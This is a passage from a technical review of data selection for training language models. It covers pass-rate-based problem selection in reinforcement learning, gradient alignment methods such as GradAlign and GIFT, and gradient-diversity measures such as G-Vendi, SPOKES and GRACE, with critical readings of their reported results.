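When the pass rate falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the multiplier shrinks 25-fold without the division and only 5-fold with it. The gap between s₁ and s₀ also differs between problems, so two problems with the same pass rate can have very different gradient norms.

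The peak at one half also depends on the training objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes each method's average gradient as a weight times the gradient of the pass rate p. The weight is 1 for plain reinforcement learning and 1/√(p(1 − p)) for GRPO, which gives extra weight to both very easy and very hard problems. The paper argues for 1/p, the weight ordinary log loss would give, and approximates it with a finite number of attempts. This produces the largest gradients on the hardest problems. In training runs with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the method matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics tests. A problem with a low pass rate can therefore be worth training on, provided some attempts succeed.

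### Selecting by pass rate

Mahrooghi's team train a small language model to predict the standard deviation of the rewards from the question alone, and train the main model on the questions with the highest predictions. The predictor keeps learning from recent attempts and can score questions the main model has never tried, which matters because their pool has more than 3 million mathematics problems. The predictor occupies one of the eight GPUs, so they cut the main model's batch by an eighth to compare methods on equal hardware. The table compares accuracy with uniform sampling and with PCL, an earlier method that predicts the pass rate and picks questions near a target difficulty.

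| Model | Uniform | PCL | Goldilocks | Steps saved by Goldilocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0 | 14.5 | 20.0 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 37.5 | 44.6 | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.0 | 53.9 | 56.7 | 42% |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 40.1 | 38.4 | 44.3 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 50.6 | 52.6 | 49% |

The last column gives the reduction in steps needed to reach the final accuracy of uniform sampling. Goldilocks gains about 3 to 4 points on every model, while PCL does worse than uniform sampling on four of the five. Both methods target questions of intermediate difficulty, so the pass-rate formula can't explain the difference. The quality of the predictions probably matters a lot.

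In *Learning-Zone Energy*, Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026) select problems after the model has attempted them. They score every problem in the batch and update the model on the top 40%. The score is 4p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, multiplied by the problem's failure rate at the start of training and by a factor that grows when the pass rate has recently risen. In eight combinations of Qwen models and training sets, average accuracy was 0.2 to 4 points higher than when training on the whole batch. The paper's headline gain of 45.9% is relative, from 12.2% to 17.8% on AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions.

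A comparison on one training set shows the effect of using out-of-date scores. Each figure is an average over three mathematics tests and uses the best result from any point in training, which overstates the performance of every method.

| Problems used | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 32.6 | 47.5 |
| Random 40% | 31.5 | 46.7 |
| Filtered once, before training | 35.3 | 46.6 |
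| Dropped for good once all attempts agree | 29.4 | 42.5 |
| Top 40%, rescored at every step | 37.9 | 50.0 |

The one-off filter, which removes problems that the starting model always solves or always fails, helped the smaller model but not the larger one. Permanent removal did worst, probably because a problem the model always fails now may become useful later in training. *VCRL* (2025) makes the same point about problems that are hard early in training. Solved problems can also become useful again if the model forgets how to solve them. *DARE* (2026) therefore samples mostly around a pass rate of one half but gives every problem some chance of being selected.

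The measured pass rate is also a rough estimate. In *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025), two problems each had a measured pass rate of 1 at the last sampling step. Over 32 attempts, the model solved one every time and the other only 69% of the time.

### Gradient norm and its stand-ins

Few of these methods compute a gradient norm for each problem, partly because the norm is biased towards short answers. LESS discards the norm for the same reason. *LearnAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with p(1 − p). The method scales each problem's gradient to length 1, multiplies it by p(1 − p), and keeps the problems whose gradients then have the highest average dot product with those of the rest of the training set.

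The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Accuracy was 77.5% with LearnAlign, 75.6% with random selection and 77.0% with all the problems. Removing the p(1 − p) factor from LearnAlign lowered its accuracy to 75.6%, the same as random selection. In a comparison using 17,000 competition problems, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 42.4% over five tests when trained on 1,000 problems chosen by LearnAlign, 34.8% with 1,000 chosen at random and 44.9% with the full set. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 54.6%, 48.1% and 58.9%, respectively.

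LearnAlign scores the problems only once, after a short warm-up run. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same 1,000 selected problems for 2,000 steps still beat full-data training on all three reported tests. This is some evidence that a subset can stay useful after its scores are out of date, but the experiment did not include an equally long run on 1,000 random problems.

Other studies use the average absolute advantage in place of gradient norm. *Learning on the Job* (2025) argues for selecting data by this average, and *PAC* (2026) uses it to choose among tasks. With 0/1 rewards and GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the average is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate, so it adds no information beyond p.

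In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained three models on two mixtures of tasks, sampling tasks with larger gradient norms more often. Average accuracy was lower than with equal sampling in five of the six comparisons, by up to 3.7 points. Within a single task, larger norms tended to accompany larger gains, so the norm may still help to compare similar problems.

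A rise in gradient norm during training is weaker evidence. *CurES* (2025) reports that its selection method kept norms higher and interprets this as a more informative learning signal. But favouring problems of medium difficulty tends to raise the norm whether or not the model learns more from them. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) rewards answers with *small* gradients, but it computes the norm from the ordinary language-model loss on an answer, without an advantage term, so this norm measures something different from the size of a GRPO update.

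### GradAlign and wrong rewards

A wrong reward can also produce a large gradient. Suppose a faulty checker accepts or rejects each attempt at random with equal probability. The accepted and rejected attempts are then the same on average, so s₁ equals s₀ and the expected gradient is zero. Any particular group of attempts still produces a gradient, but it is all noise. The problem nevertheless looks ideal by its pass rate, which is one half.

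Cui and colleagues' theoretical argument for intermediate pass rates doesn't exclude this case. They prove that the variance of a problem's gradient, over repeated groups of n attempts, is roughly p(1 − p)/n times the mean squared length of s, and they treat high variance as a sign of an informative problem. However, this variance is noise from sampling a limited number of attempts, and a coin-flip reward gives the highest value the formula allows. The expected gradient is what improves the model, and the proof neglects its squared length.

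Yang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GradAlign*, use gradient alignment to avoid such problems. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a small set of trusted problems that resemble the target task, at most 200 in the standard setting. Have the model write attempts at each, and average the resulting gradients.
2. Compute a gradient for each candidate training problem in the same way, and score it by its cosine with the trusted average.
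3. Train on the top-scoring quarter of the candidates, or the top 5% when useful problems are rare.
4. After ten training steps, write new attempts and score everything again.

Yang and colleagues prove that, with 0/1 rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the length of a problem's expected gradient but not its direction. This supports using the cosine. The result does not hold for graded rewards. In their counterexample, a model gives answers worth 0, 1 and 3 equally often. The true gradient is proportional to (−4, −1, 5), but with groups of two attempts GRPO's expected gradient is proportional to (−1, 0, 1).

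GradAlign was tested on three kinds of flawed data. The accuracy filter in the table follows *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) and selects the problems with pass rates closest to one half. The figures are test accuracy in per cent.

| Selection method | Half the problems have random rewards | Target problems are rare | Low-value web problems |
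|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.2 | 10.4 | 45.0 |
| Accuracy filter | 15.2 | 15.2 | 44.3 |
| LearnAlign | 39.1 | 28.2 | 45.0 |
| GradAlign | 44.4 | 34.0 | 47.1 |

In the random-reward test, Yang and colleagues replaced the rewards for half the problems with coin flips. These problems made up 82% of the accuracy filter's first selection and 87% of its selection after 100 steps, compared with 18% and 30% for GradAlign. Selecting by dot product, which includes the gradient norm, gave lower accuracy than selecting by cosine. Coin flips are an especially difficult case for an accuracy filter, whereas a wrong reference answer usually makes every attempt fail, so the filter would discard the problem.

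The second test targeted Countdown, a number puzzle that made up 12% of the pool. The model rarely solved these puzzles at first, so they made up only 8% of the accuracy filter's initial choices, compared with 93% of GradAlign's. Ten trusted puzzles were enough to reach 32.7%. A simple text search could presumably have found the puzzles too, but the experiment didn't include one as a baseline.

The third test used a web collection of 808,000 problems, many of them too simple for a model to learn much from. GradAlign beat random selection by 2.1 points on average, but by less than one point on two of the five test sets. For the larger model, Yang's team first removed problems with pass rates below 0.2 or above 0.8, so selection there used both pass rate and alignment.

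Individual alignment scores are very noisy. When the team scored problems twice, with 32 new attempts per problem each time, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.30. The correlation reached 0.79 with 512 attempts per problem, but the main experiments used 16 or 64. GradAlign therefore probably works more by separating broad groups, such as puzzles from other problems, than by ranking single problems accurately.

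The repeated scoring adds about 65% to the computation, but the table compares methods after equal numbers of training steps. Yang and colleagues argue that more training would not let random selection catch up, because its accuracy on competition mathematics began to fall after step 120. That evidence comes only from the web-problem test.

### GIFT and teacher guidance

A problem that the model always fails gives no reward gradient, however problems are selected. A worked solution can still guide the model on such a problem, but imitating it may conflict with what the rewards favour. *GIFT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) filters this guidance token by token instead of selecting problems. The guidance comes from a teacher, which is the same model given a reference solution. At each token of the model's own attempt, the teacher's predictions give an imitation gradient d, and the rewards give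 a gradient r. Both are gradients with respect to the model's raw outputs, not its parameters.

GIFT splits d into a part along r, with signed length a, and a perpendicular part of length b. If a is negative, the teacher's guidance opposes the reward gradient, and the token's score is a. Otherwise its score is b, which favours guidance that the reward gradient doesn't already contain. Tokens without a usable reward gradient score 0. The method keeps the teacher's guidance for the highest-scoring tokens and gradually reduces their number to zero, so the end of training uses only rewards.

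One of the paper's theorems supports the preference for perpendicular guidance by applying the gradient diversity ratio to the two gradients, r and d. If their lengths are fixed and a is not negative, the ratio rises with b. When a is negative, the ratio keeps rising as the gradients conflict more (it reaches 2, for example, when gradients of equal length are 120° apart), so GIFT checks the sign of a before it rewards diversity. The batch-size theorem has no such check because it concerns how efficiently gradients combine, not whether each one is worth following.

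The score b also depends on gradient norm. A perpendicular teacher gradient gives a ratio of 1 regardless of its length, but tripling its length triples b. Li, Gao and colleagues tested these components separately on Qwen3-8B, averaging accuracy over the AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 competitions.

| Teacher guidance kept | Average | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 76.6 | 65.8 |
| All tokens | 77.5 | 66.4 |
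| Random tokens | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| Largest teacher gradient norm | 76.9 | 68.1 |
| Largest b, ignoring conflict | 77.0 | 66.7 |
| GIFT | 79.0 | 71.1 |

Choosing tokens by the teacher's gradient norm or b alone did no better on average than choosing them at random. The complete rule did better than random, but its lead over using all tokens comes entirely from the 30 questions of AIME 2025. On AIME 2024 the two were equal, and on AMC 2023 GIFT was 0.3 points behind. The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 9.5% relative to the model before this training, which corresponds to a rise from 35.0% to 38.3% on AIME 2025 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. GRPO without a teacher reached 35.6%.

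## Comparisons of whole datasets by gradient diversity

Several studies test whether gradient diversity predicts which of two finished datasets will train the better model. Scores for single examples or problems don't predict this. The researchers measure how much the gradients differ within each dataset, train a model on each, and check whether greater diversity goes with higher accuracy. In the largest of these studies, Jung and colleagues introduced G-Vendi, the entropy score they compute on normalised gradients.

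### How G-Vendi works

Each training example is a question with an answer. The method computes the gradient of the loss on the answer, using Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small public language model, as the proxy, without first training it on the data. It scales each gradient to length 1 and multiplies it by a random matrix of 1s and −1s, which compresses it from about half a billion numbers to 1,024 and roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. G-Vendi is the entropy score of the compressed gradients, exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table of cosines divided by n, the number of examples.

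With 100,000 examples the table would have ten billion entries, but the method never has to build it. If the rows of G are the compressed gradients, the full table is GGᵀ/n, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the 1,024 by 1,024 matrix GᵀG/n. The computation therefore grows in proportion to n, while averaging the cosines of all pairs grows with n². The score can't exceed 1,024, however large or varied the dataset, because the smaller matrix has only 1,024 eigenvalues.

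LESS did barely better than random selection when its model had no warm-up training on the data, so it is surprising that G-Vendi works with a proxy that has had no such training. Jung and colleagues suggest that comparing training examples with one another is easier than estimating their effect on a target. The choice of proxy still matters. On sets of 10,000 mathematics problems, G-Vendi's Spearman correlation with the trained model's accuracy was 0.90 with the standard proxy and 0.91 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but 0.77 with the version of the Qwen model that had no instruction tuning.

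### Three hundred training sets

Jung and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model write 1.5 million mathematics problems with solutions, using problems from GSM8K and MATH (a set of competition questions) as examples. They made a second pool of the same size for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They drew 300 training sets from the two pools, each with 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples.

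Random subsets of one pool all have nearly the same diversity, so the team also built sets to be more or less diverse. They made the more diverse sets by grouping the pool into clusters and sampling evenly across them. To make the less diverse sets, they started with a few examples and kept adding others that closely resembled those already in the set. They used both gradients and text embeddings to judge resemblance, and mixed some of the sets to get intermediate levels of diversity.

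They then trained Llama-3.2-1B on each mathematics set and DeBERTa-v3-large on each NLI set, and tested each trained model on seven out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmarks for its task. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy of the same model trained on the whole pool, so a few points count for more on a hard test than on an easy one. The table gives Spearman correlations between each measure and this relative accuracy. The last column uses the GSM8K and MATH test sets, which come from the same sources as the examples that seeded the pool.

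| Measure | Mathematics, OOD | NLI, OOD | Mathematics, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Entropy of reasoning skills | 0.81 | not tested | 0.70 |
| Entropy score on text embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Average distance between embeddings | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Entropy of word pairs | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Average perplexity | −0.63 | 0.60 | −0.34 |

G-Vendi has the highest correlation in every column, although the embedding model is 14 times larger than G-Vendi's proxy. The skill measure comes closest in mathematics, but it needs a large language model to label the skills each problem uses.

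On the OOD tests, a diverse set of 10,000 examples often beat a less diverse set of 100,000. Size mattered more on the in-distribution tests. Very low diversity reduced accuracy on those tests, but once a set of 100,000 had a diversity score above about 40, more diversity did not reliably help. This difference fits the original argument for spread, which assumed that the test examples could be anything. However, the two kinds of test are not fully separate, since one of the OOD benchmarks, GSM-IC, is made of GSM8K problems with irrelevant details added.

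High correlations are easier to get when the datasets vary so widely in diversity. A set grown by adding close neighbours probably contains many near-copies, and any sensible measure should rank it below a set spread evenly over the pool. The correlations are weaker evidence that G-Vendi can help someone choose between two datasets already assembled with reasonable care.

The results seem to carry over to other models. The team trained three models on five of the 10,000-problem sets, and all three were more accurate when trained on the more diverse sets. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy differed by up to 25.4% between sets.

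### Reasoning patterns and personas

Diversity measures based on embeddings and on gradients can rank the same datasets differently. To test which kind of variety each measure captures, Jung and colleagues generated two sets of 100,000 mathematics problems by prompting a model with example problems and a persona, a short description of a fictional person. DiverseReason used 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, while DiversePersona used 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. DiversePersona therefore had more variety in topic and wording but fewer kinds of reasoning. The team trained models on samples from both sets.

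| Dataset | Examples used | Relative OOD accuracy | G-Vendi | Embedding entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseReason | 10,000 | 54.8 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| DiversePersona | 10,000 | 38.2 | 51.9 | 24.5 |
| DiverseReason | 50,000 | 63.5 | 103.6 | 30.8 |
| DiversePersona | 50,000 | 42.1 | 87.9 | 31.2 |

G-Vendi is higher for the more useful dataset at both sizes, while the embedding score is higher for the less useful one. At 50,000 examples, the embedding scores differ by less than their standard deviation over five runs, so the embedding score barely distinguishes two datasets whose accuracies are 21 points apart.

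For example, for a problem about three children's Pokémon cards, the nearest problem by embedding was also about Pokémon cards, while the nearest by gradient was about lemons but had almost the same chain of steps. This example was selected, though, and the team says many gradient clusters are hard to interpret. In one cluster, the NLI examples were alike only in having the key information at the start of the text.

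The test is convincing evidence that topic variety can make an embedding score misleading. It is less informative about how small a difference between datasets G-Vendi can detect. One dataset had 100 times as many example problems as the other, so counting the problems would also have given the right ranking.

### Prismatic Synthesis

If spread helps, a researcher who generates synthetic data can aim for the gradient directions that are still rare. Prismatic Synthesis, from the same paper, does this in a loop:

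1. Compute the proxy's gradient for every example collected so far and sort the examples into clusters, with one cluster for every hundred examples.
2. Prompt a language model with five random examples from the collection to write new ones.
3. Keep a new example only if it falls in one of the smaller half of the clusters, then repeat.

For mathematics, Jung and colleagues generated new problems starting from 94,000 existing ones and had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model write three solutions to each. They kept a problem if at least two of the answers agreed. PrismMath-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting million problems, averaged 75.3% on seven benchmarks. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from solutions by a 671-billion-parameter model, averaged 72.8%. PrismMath-7B beat it on six of the seven benchmarks and had the highest score of all the models compared on four.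 For NLI, training on 515,000 synthetic examples gave an average of 74.3% on eight benchmarks, compared with 66.2% for a mixture of 943,000 examples from established datasets.

These comparisons don't isolate diversity, because the datasets also differ in who or what wrote them and in how they were filtered. In a more relevant experiment, the team compared Prismatic Synthesis with ordinary generation from examples and with generation guided by personas. Personas helped most below 5,000 problems. Both alternatives stopped improving between 50,000 and 100,000 problems, while Prismatic Synthesis kept improving. The team tested the alternatives only up to 100,000 problems, so there is no direct comparison for Prismatic Synthesis's gains beyond that point.

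### Selecting pretraining text for high G-Vendi

A correlation between G-Vendi and accuracy doesn't show that raising G-Vendi would raise accuracy. *Spokes* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by choosing pretraining text to maximise G-Vendi. Yejin Choi co-wrote both papers, so this is a follow-up rather than an independent replication.

Their method, SPOKES, gives the documents weights that add up to 1. It repeatedly adjusts the weights to increase the entropy score of the weighted collection, then keeps the documents with the largest weights. An optional second term favours documents that a classifier rates as educational. To save computation, SPOKES uses only the gradients for the last two layers of a 0.6-billion-parameter proxy. In a check on 100 documents, the similarities between these partial gradients had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with those between full gradients.

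The team selected about half of each of two web collections, DCLM and the less heavily filtered FineWeb, and trained a new billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each selection. The table gives average accuracy on ten benchmarks.

| Text selected by | DCLM | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| Removing near-duplicates | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| G-Vendi | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Quality classifier | 53.0 | 44.6 |
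| G-Vendi and quality | 54.0 | 46.5 |

Selecting for G-Vendi alone raises average accuracy by about half a point. Lee and colleagues call this a consistent improvement, but the results have no error bars, and scores on individual benchmarks changed by much more. On FineWeb, accuracy rose by 6.9 points on CommonsenseQA and fell by 6.6 on BoolQ, and the average gain disappears if CommonsenseQA is excluded. On DCLM, accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell. Only HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, improved clearly on both datasets.

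The gain is also small for such a large change in the score. A random sample of 500,000 DCLM documents had a G-Vendi of 315, and the best 500,000 by SPOKES had 804, out of a possible 1,024. Removing near-duplicates raised the score by only 7. Random web text may already be diverse enough that more diversity adds little, much as in-distribution accuracy levelled off in the mathematics experiments. The selected documents were also longer than random ones, averaging 1,482 tokens against 1,230, which could account for some of the difference.

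Combining diversity with quality worked better than either alone, with gains of 1.5 and 1.4 points over random selection. The combined DCLM selection had a lower average quality rating than the one chosen by quality alone (2.95 against 3.18) but trained a better model. This is the paper's best evidence that gradient diversity is a useful addition to an existing filter, though it also lacks repeated runs.

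### Diversity and data quality

Jung and colleagues warn that the strong correlation appears only when researchers carefully control data quality, and that G-Vendi alone can't compare datasets from different sources. One likely reason is that examples with wrong answers tend to have gradients that align poorly with the rest, so adding them can make a dataset look more diverse while making it worse.

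*Beyond Scale* (Miranda, Lee and colleagues, 2023) measures text datasets with an older measure, the Task2Vec diversity coefficient, which compares batches of text instead of single examples. For each batch, the method fine-tunes the last layer of GPT-2 and records the average squared gradient of every parameter, using words that the model itself predicts as labels. These averages form a profile of which parameters matter for that batch. The coefficient is the average cosine distance between the profiles of different batches. Squaring removes the sign, so opposite gradients count as the same, as they do with the entropy score.

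The coefficient was 0.24 for C4, a large web collection, and 0.05 for text that repeats one token almost all the time. It was highest for tokens drawn uniformly at random, at 0.40, which Miranda and colleagues use as a conceptual upper limit. Since random tokens are pure noise, a high coefficient does not by itself show that a dataset is useful.

They also pretrained 44 models, with 51 million to 7 billion parameters, on patent texts (coefficient 0.158), medical abstracts (0.168) or a mixture of the two (0.195). Loss on general web text fell as the coefficient rose, with an average R² of about 0.8, and the paper concludes that diversity causes better performance. But there were only three datasets, and with three points, unrelated numbers would give an R² above 0.8 about 30% of the time. Training more models on the same datasets does not add points. The datasets also differ in subject and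 style, so the mixture may have done better because it covers more of what appears on the web.

In *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) develop a measure closer to G-Vendi. They also normalise per-example gradients, because BADGE-style selection worked poorly in their early trials, favouring short responses and large gradient norms. They build a table of similarities between examples and take its determinant, which is large when the examples are spread out. For two examples with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², so it is 1 when c is 0, 0.19 when c is 0.9 and 0 when the examples are identical.

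Their log-determinant distance compares a dataset's table L with the table R of an equally large set of random directions:

distance = (1/n) log(det R / det L)

A smaller distance means a more diverse dataset. The method uses a similarity that falls off exponentially with squared distance, because with cosine similarity the determinant would be zero for any dataset with more examples than gradient dimensions. The determinant is far more sensitive to duplicates than the entropy score. One exact copy makes the determinant zero, however varied the other examples are, but would hardly change the entropy score of a large dataset.

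Wang, Shen and colleagues report that diversity measured this way correlates with how well the trained model follows instructions. However, people wrote some of the instruction datasets and language models of varying strength wrote others, so the more diverse datasets may also have better answers, which could explain part of the correlation. G-Vendi itself does poorly at choosing between teacher models in experiments by Panigrahi and colleagues.

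Drawing every dataset from a single pool, as in the G-Vendi study, removes differences between authors but doesn't guarantee that the subsets are equally good. Average perplexity also predicted OOD accuracy in that study, with a correlation of −0.63 in mathematics and 0.60 in NLI, so the subsets evidently differed in more than diversity. Some may have had easier problems or more wrong solutions. One model also wrote all the examples for both tasks, so the correlation of 0.9 is good evidence about how to sample from a synthetic pool of this kind, but much weaker evidence about how to choose between pools.

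### Groups with equal individual scores

Jiao and Xiong use a stricter control. They measure an example's individual influence as the change in loss on a small reference set after one training step on that example alone. They then build groups of synthetic examples with nearly the same average individual influence, drawing each group from 1 to 20 clusters of related texts to vary the contents. Finally, they measure the change in loss after one step on each whole group.

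The groups' joint effects differed much more than their average individual effects. To see how this can happen, suppose a model with two parameters starts at (0, 0), and the reference loss is half the squared distance to (1, 0), so it starts at 0.5. Group A has two examples that would each move the model to (0.5, 0). Group B has one example that would move it to (0.6, 0.3) and another that would move it to (0.6, −0.3). All these points are 0.5 away from (1, 0), so each example on its own lowers the loss to 0.125. Training on a whole group averages the steps. Group A still moves the model to (0.5, 0), but group B moves it to (0.6, 0), where the loss is 0.08, because the sideways movements cancel.

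Group B is both more diverse and better, but only because the individual scores are equal. If its examples had moved the model to (0.5, 0.3) and (0.5, −0.3), the group would have ended where group A did. The individual scores would have underestimated group B's usefulness because of its diversity, but its data would have been no more useful than group A's.

Jiao and Xiong's bound on the gap between average and joint effects uses the within-group gradient variance. The measured gap has a Spearman correlation of 0.58 to 0.63 with a different quantity, 1 minus the mean pairwise cosine. This is essentially the same variance after scaling every gradient to length 1, so the correlation supports the claim that gradient direction matters but doesn't test whether gradient norm does.

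The bound also assumes plain gradient steps, whereas the experiment measures the effects of one step of AdamW. On its first step, AdamW moves each parameter by nearly the same amount whatever the size of its gradient, which may be why a measure without gradient norm works well here.

Measuring joint effects takes a training step for every group, so the team also used gradient diversity to decide which groups to measure. The most diverse 20% of groups included 75% of those in the top tenth by joint effect, while a random 20% included only 20% of them. When the team computed gradients for only a tenth of the examples in each group, choosing by diversity still found 69%. As in the example with groups A and B, most of the top groups were among the most diverse, but this need not happen in a pool where individual scores vary.

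Models were then trained on selected groups. The table gives average accuracy for a 400-million-parameter model in continued pretraining and a 1.5-billion-parameter model in reinforcement learning. The headings give the number of examples per group.

| Groups selected by | Pretraining, 5,120 | Pretraining, 10,240 | Reinforcement learning, 128 | Reinforcement learning, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30.9 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 34.0 |
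| Average individual effect | 31.2 | 30.5 | 33.5 | 34.2 |
| Joint effect | 32.0 | 31.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 |

Selecting by joint effect was best in all four settings. Selecting by individual scores did about as well as random choice, as expected when all the groups have nearly the same average score. But most of the differences are small. In the first column, nearly all of joint selection's lead over individual selection comes from SQuAD, a reading test on which the models scored 16.2% and 10.3%, respectively.

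SQuAD has an even larger effect in a second experiment, on web text rephrased by a language model. GradSim ranks texts by how well their gradients align with the reference set's. GREATS and GMRel also lower a text's score if it resembles texts already chosen. This penalty was probably negligible in the original GREATS experiments, but here it adds up over thousands of selected texts and can change the ranking. With one rephrased version per source, average accuracy was 28.9% for GradSim, 30.4% for random selection, 31.4% for GMRel and 31.9% for GREATS. GradSim also chose the least diverse groups.

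Jiao and Xiong conclude that synthetic data needs selection methods that account for interactions between examples. Alignment alone did badly, but the case for penalising overlap depends heavily on one benchmark, SQuAD, where GREATS scored 24.2% and random selection 9.8%. Over the other seven benchmarks, random selection was slightly ahead of both GREATS and GMRel. The same happened with ten rephrased versions per source. With fifty, random selection had the highest average even with SQuAD included, until the team tripled the strength of GMRel's penalty.

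### Measures without gradients

Embedding a text takes one forward pass, which is usually less work than computing its gradient, so a measure that needs no gradients would be preferable if it predicted accuracy equally well. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) sorts such measures into two broad classes. Distance-based measures use the distances between pairs or neighbours, while spectral measures, such as the entropy score and the log-determinant, use the eigenvalues of the whole similarity table. NovelSum, a newer measure, combines elements of both.

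In Jiao and Xiong's experiments, the entropy score on embeddings had a correlation of at most 0.48 with the gap between individual and joint effects. The best gradient-free measure compared how much a group's texts shrink when compressed together with how much they shrink when compressed one by one. Its correlation reached 0.57 in one setting, close to that of gradient diversity, but varied widely between settings. Lee and colleagues found that their optimiser could raise the entropy score much further on gradients than on embeddings. They did not train a model on text selected for embedding diversity, so this result does not show whether selecting for gradient diversity or embedding diversity is more useful.

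The strongest result for embeddings comes from Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*. Their method compares a dataset with a reference set and separates two problems, text that doesn't resemble the reference and text that covers only part of it. It first finds the average distance from each text's embedding to the nearest one in the reference set. Then it finds the smallest average distance needed to turn the whole dataset into the reference set, where every part of the reference has to receive its full share. If the dataset covers the reference evenly, the two distances are the same. The diversity score is

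exp(−(second distance − first distance)/κ)

where κ is the average distance between two random texts from the reference set. Suppose the reference is half algebra and half geometry, and the dataset contains only algebra. Treat each topic as a single point, with distance d between them. Every text already matches something in the reference, so the first distance is 0. Half the texts would have to move from algebra to geometry, so the second is d/2. Two random reference texts are also d/2 apart on average, which gives a score of exp(−1), or 0.37. Full coverage would give 1.

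To test the score, the team built seven synthetic versions of GSM8K by rewriting between 0.1% and 10% of its problems many times. All the versions were about the same size, but those based on fewer original problems had less variety. The score had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with the accuracy of a Llama-3.2-1B model trained on each version, even though computing the score used only a small embedding model. Resemblance to the reference had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy.

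This is higher than any correlation in the G-Vendi study, but the test was easier. It used seven datasets instead of 300, and the seven differed mainly in their number of original problems, so counting those problems would have ranked them just as well. The design also did not test whether the score can distinguish variety of reasoning from variety of wording, which the embedding score failed to do on DiversePersona. The score needs a reference set that represents what the data should cover, while G-Vendi needs none. Wang, Manole and colleagues did not include G-Vendi in their main experiments, so it is unclear which score better predicts accuracy on the same datasets.

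## Comparisons of teachers, quality filters and tasks by gradient norm

Jung and colleagues found that spread predicts accuracy well when one model writes all the data. When different models write it, gradient norm is also informative, but smaller gradients usually mark the better data, which is the opposite of the pruning rule. Part of the reason is that each photograph in image pruning has one correct label, while a mathematics question has many correct written solutions. A large gradient on a correctly labelled photograph therefore means that the network still has something to learn from it. Of two correct solutions to a mathematics question, the one with the larger gradient is usually the one the model was less likely to write, which may only mean that its style is unfamiliar.

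### Choosing a teacher with GRACE

In knowledge distillation, where a student model trains on a teacher's answers, the most accurate teacher is often not the best one. Panigrahi and colleagues had 15 teachers answer the questions in GSM8K, each at eight temperatures (a setting that controls how random the sampled answers are), and trained LLaMA-1B on the results. A teacher's accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with its student's. The student of LLaMA-3.3-70B, the most accurate teacher, solved 44.8% of the test questions, while a student of Qwen2.5-3B, a model about a twentieth of the size, solved 52.2%.

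Training a student on every candidate set is expensive. GRACE needs only the student's gradients on a small sample of each teacher's answers, four for each of 512 questions, which is about a sixtieth of the training data. It works as follows:

1. Before any fine-tuning, compute the student's gradient on every answer, correct it for answer length, and compress it to 512 numbers.
2. Split the questions at random into ten parts, keeping all four answers to a question together.
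3. Set one part aside. Scale the gradients of the other nine parts to length 1, and find the perpendicular directions u along which they lie and the share λ of the data along each. The shares are the same eigenvalues that the entropy score uses.
4. Take the gradients of the part set aside at their full length. For each direction, average their squared components and divide by λ, then add up the results.
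5. Do the same for every other part and average the ten scores. A lower score predicts a better teacher.

For one part, the score is

Σⱼ [average of (g · uⱼ)²] / (λⱼ + ν/d)

where d is 512 and ν is a small constant that prevents division by zero when a direction is missing from the other nine parts. Because of the split, no gradient helps to define the directions that determine its own penalty. LOOM's leave-one-out averages prevent a similar kind of self-credit.

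The table compares four hypothetical datasets whose gradients lie along only two perpendicular directions. The percentages are the shares of examples along each direction. In each dataset, the held-out part has the same mix as the rest, and ν is negligible.

| Gradients | Mean squared norm | Entropy score | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10%, all of length 1 | 1.0 | 1.38 | 2 |
| 50% and 50%, all of length 1 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2 |
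| 90% of length 1, 10% of length 3 | 1.8 | 1.38 | 10 |
| 90% of length 3, 10% of length 1 | 8.2 | 1.38 | 10 |

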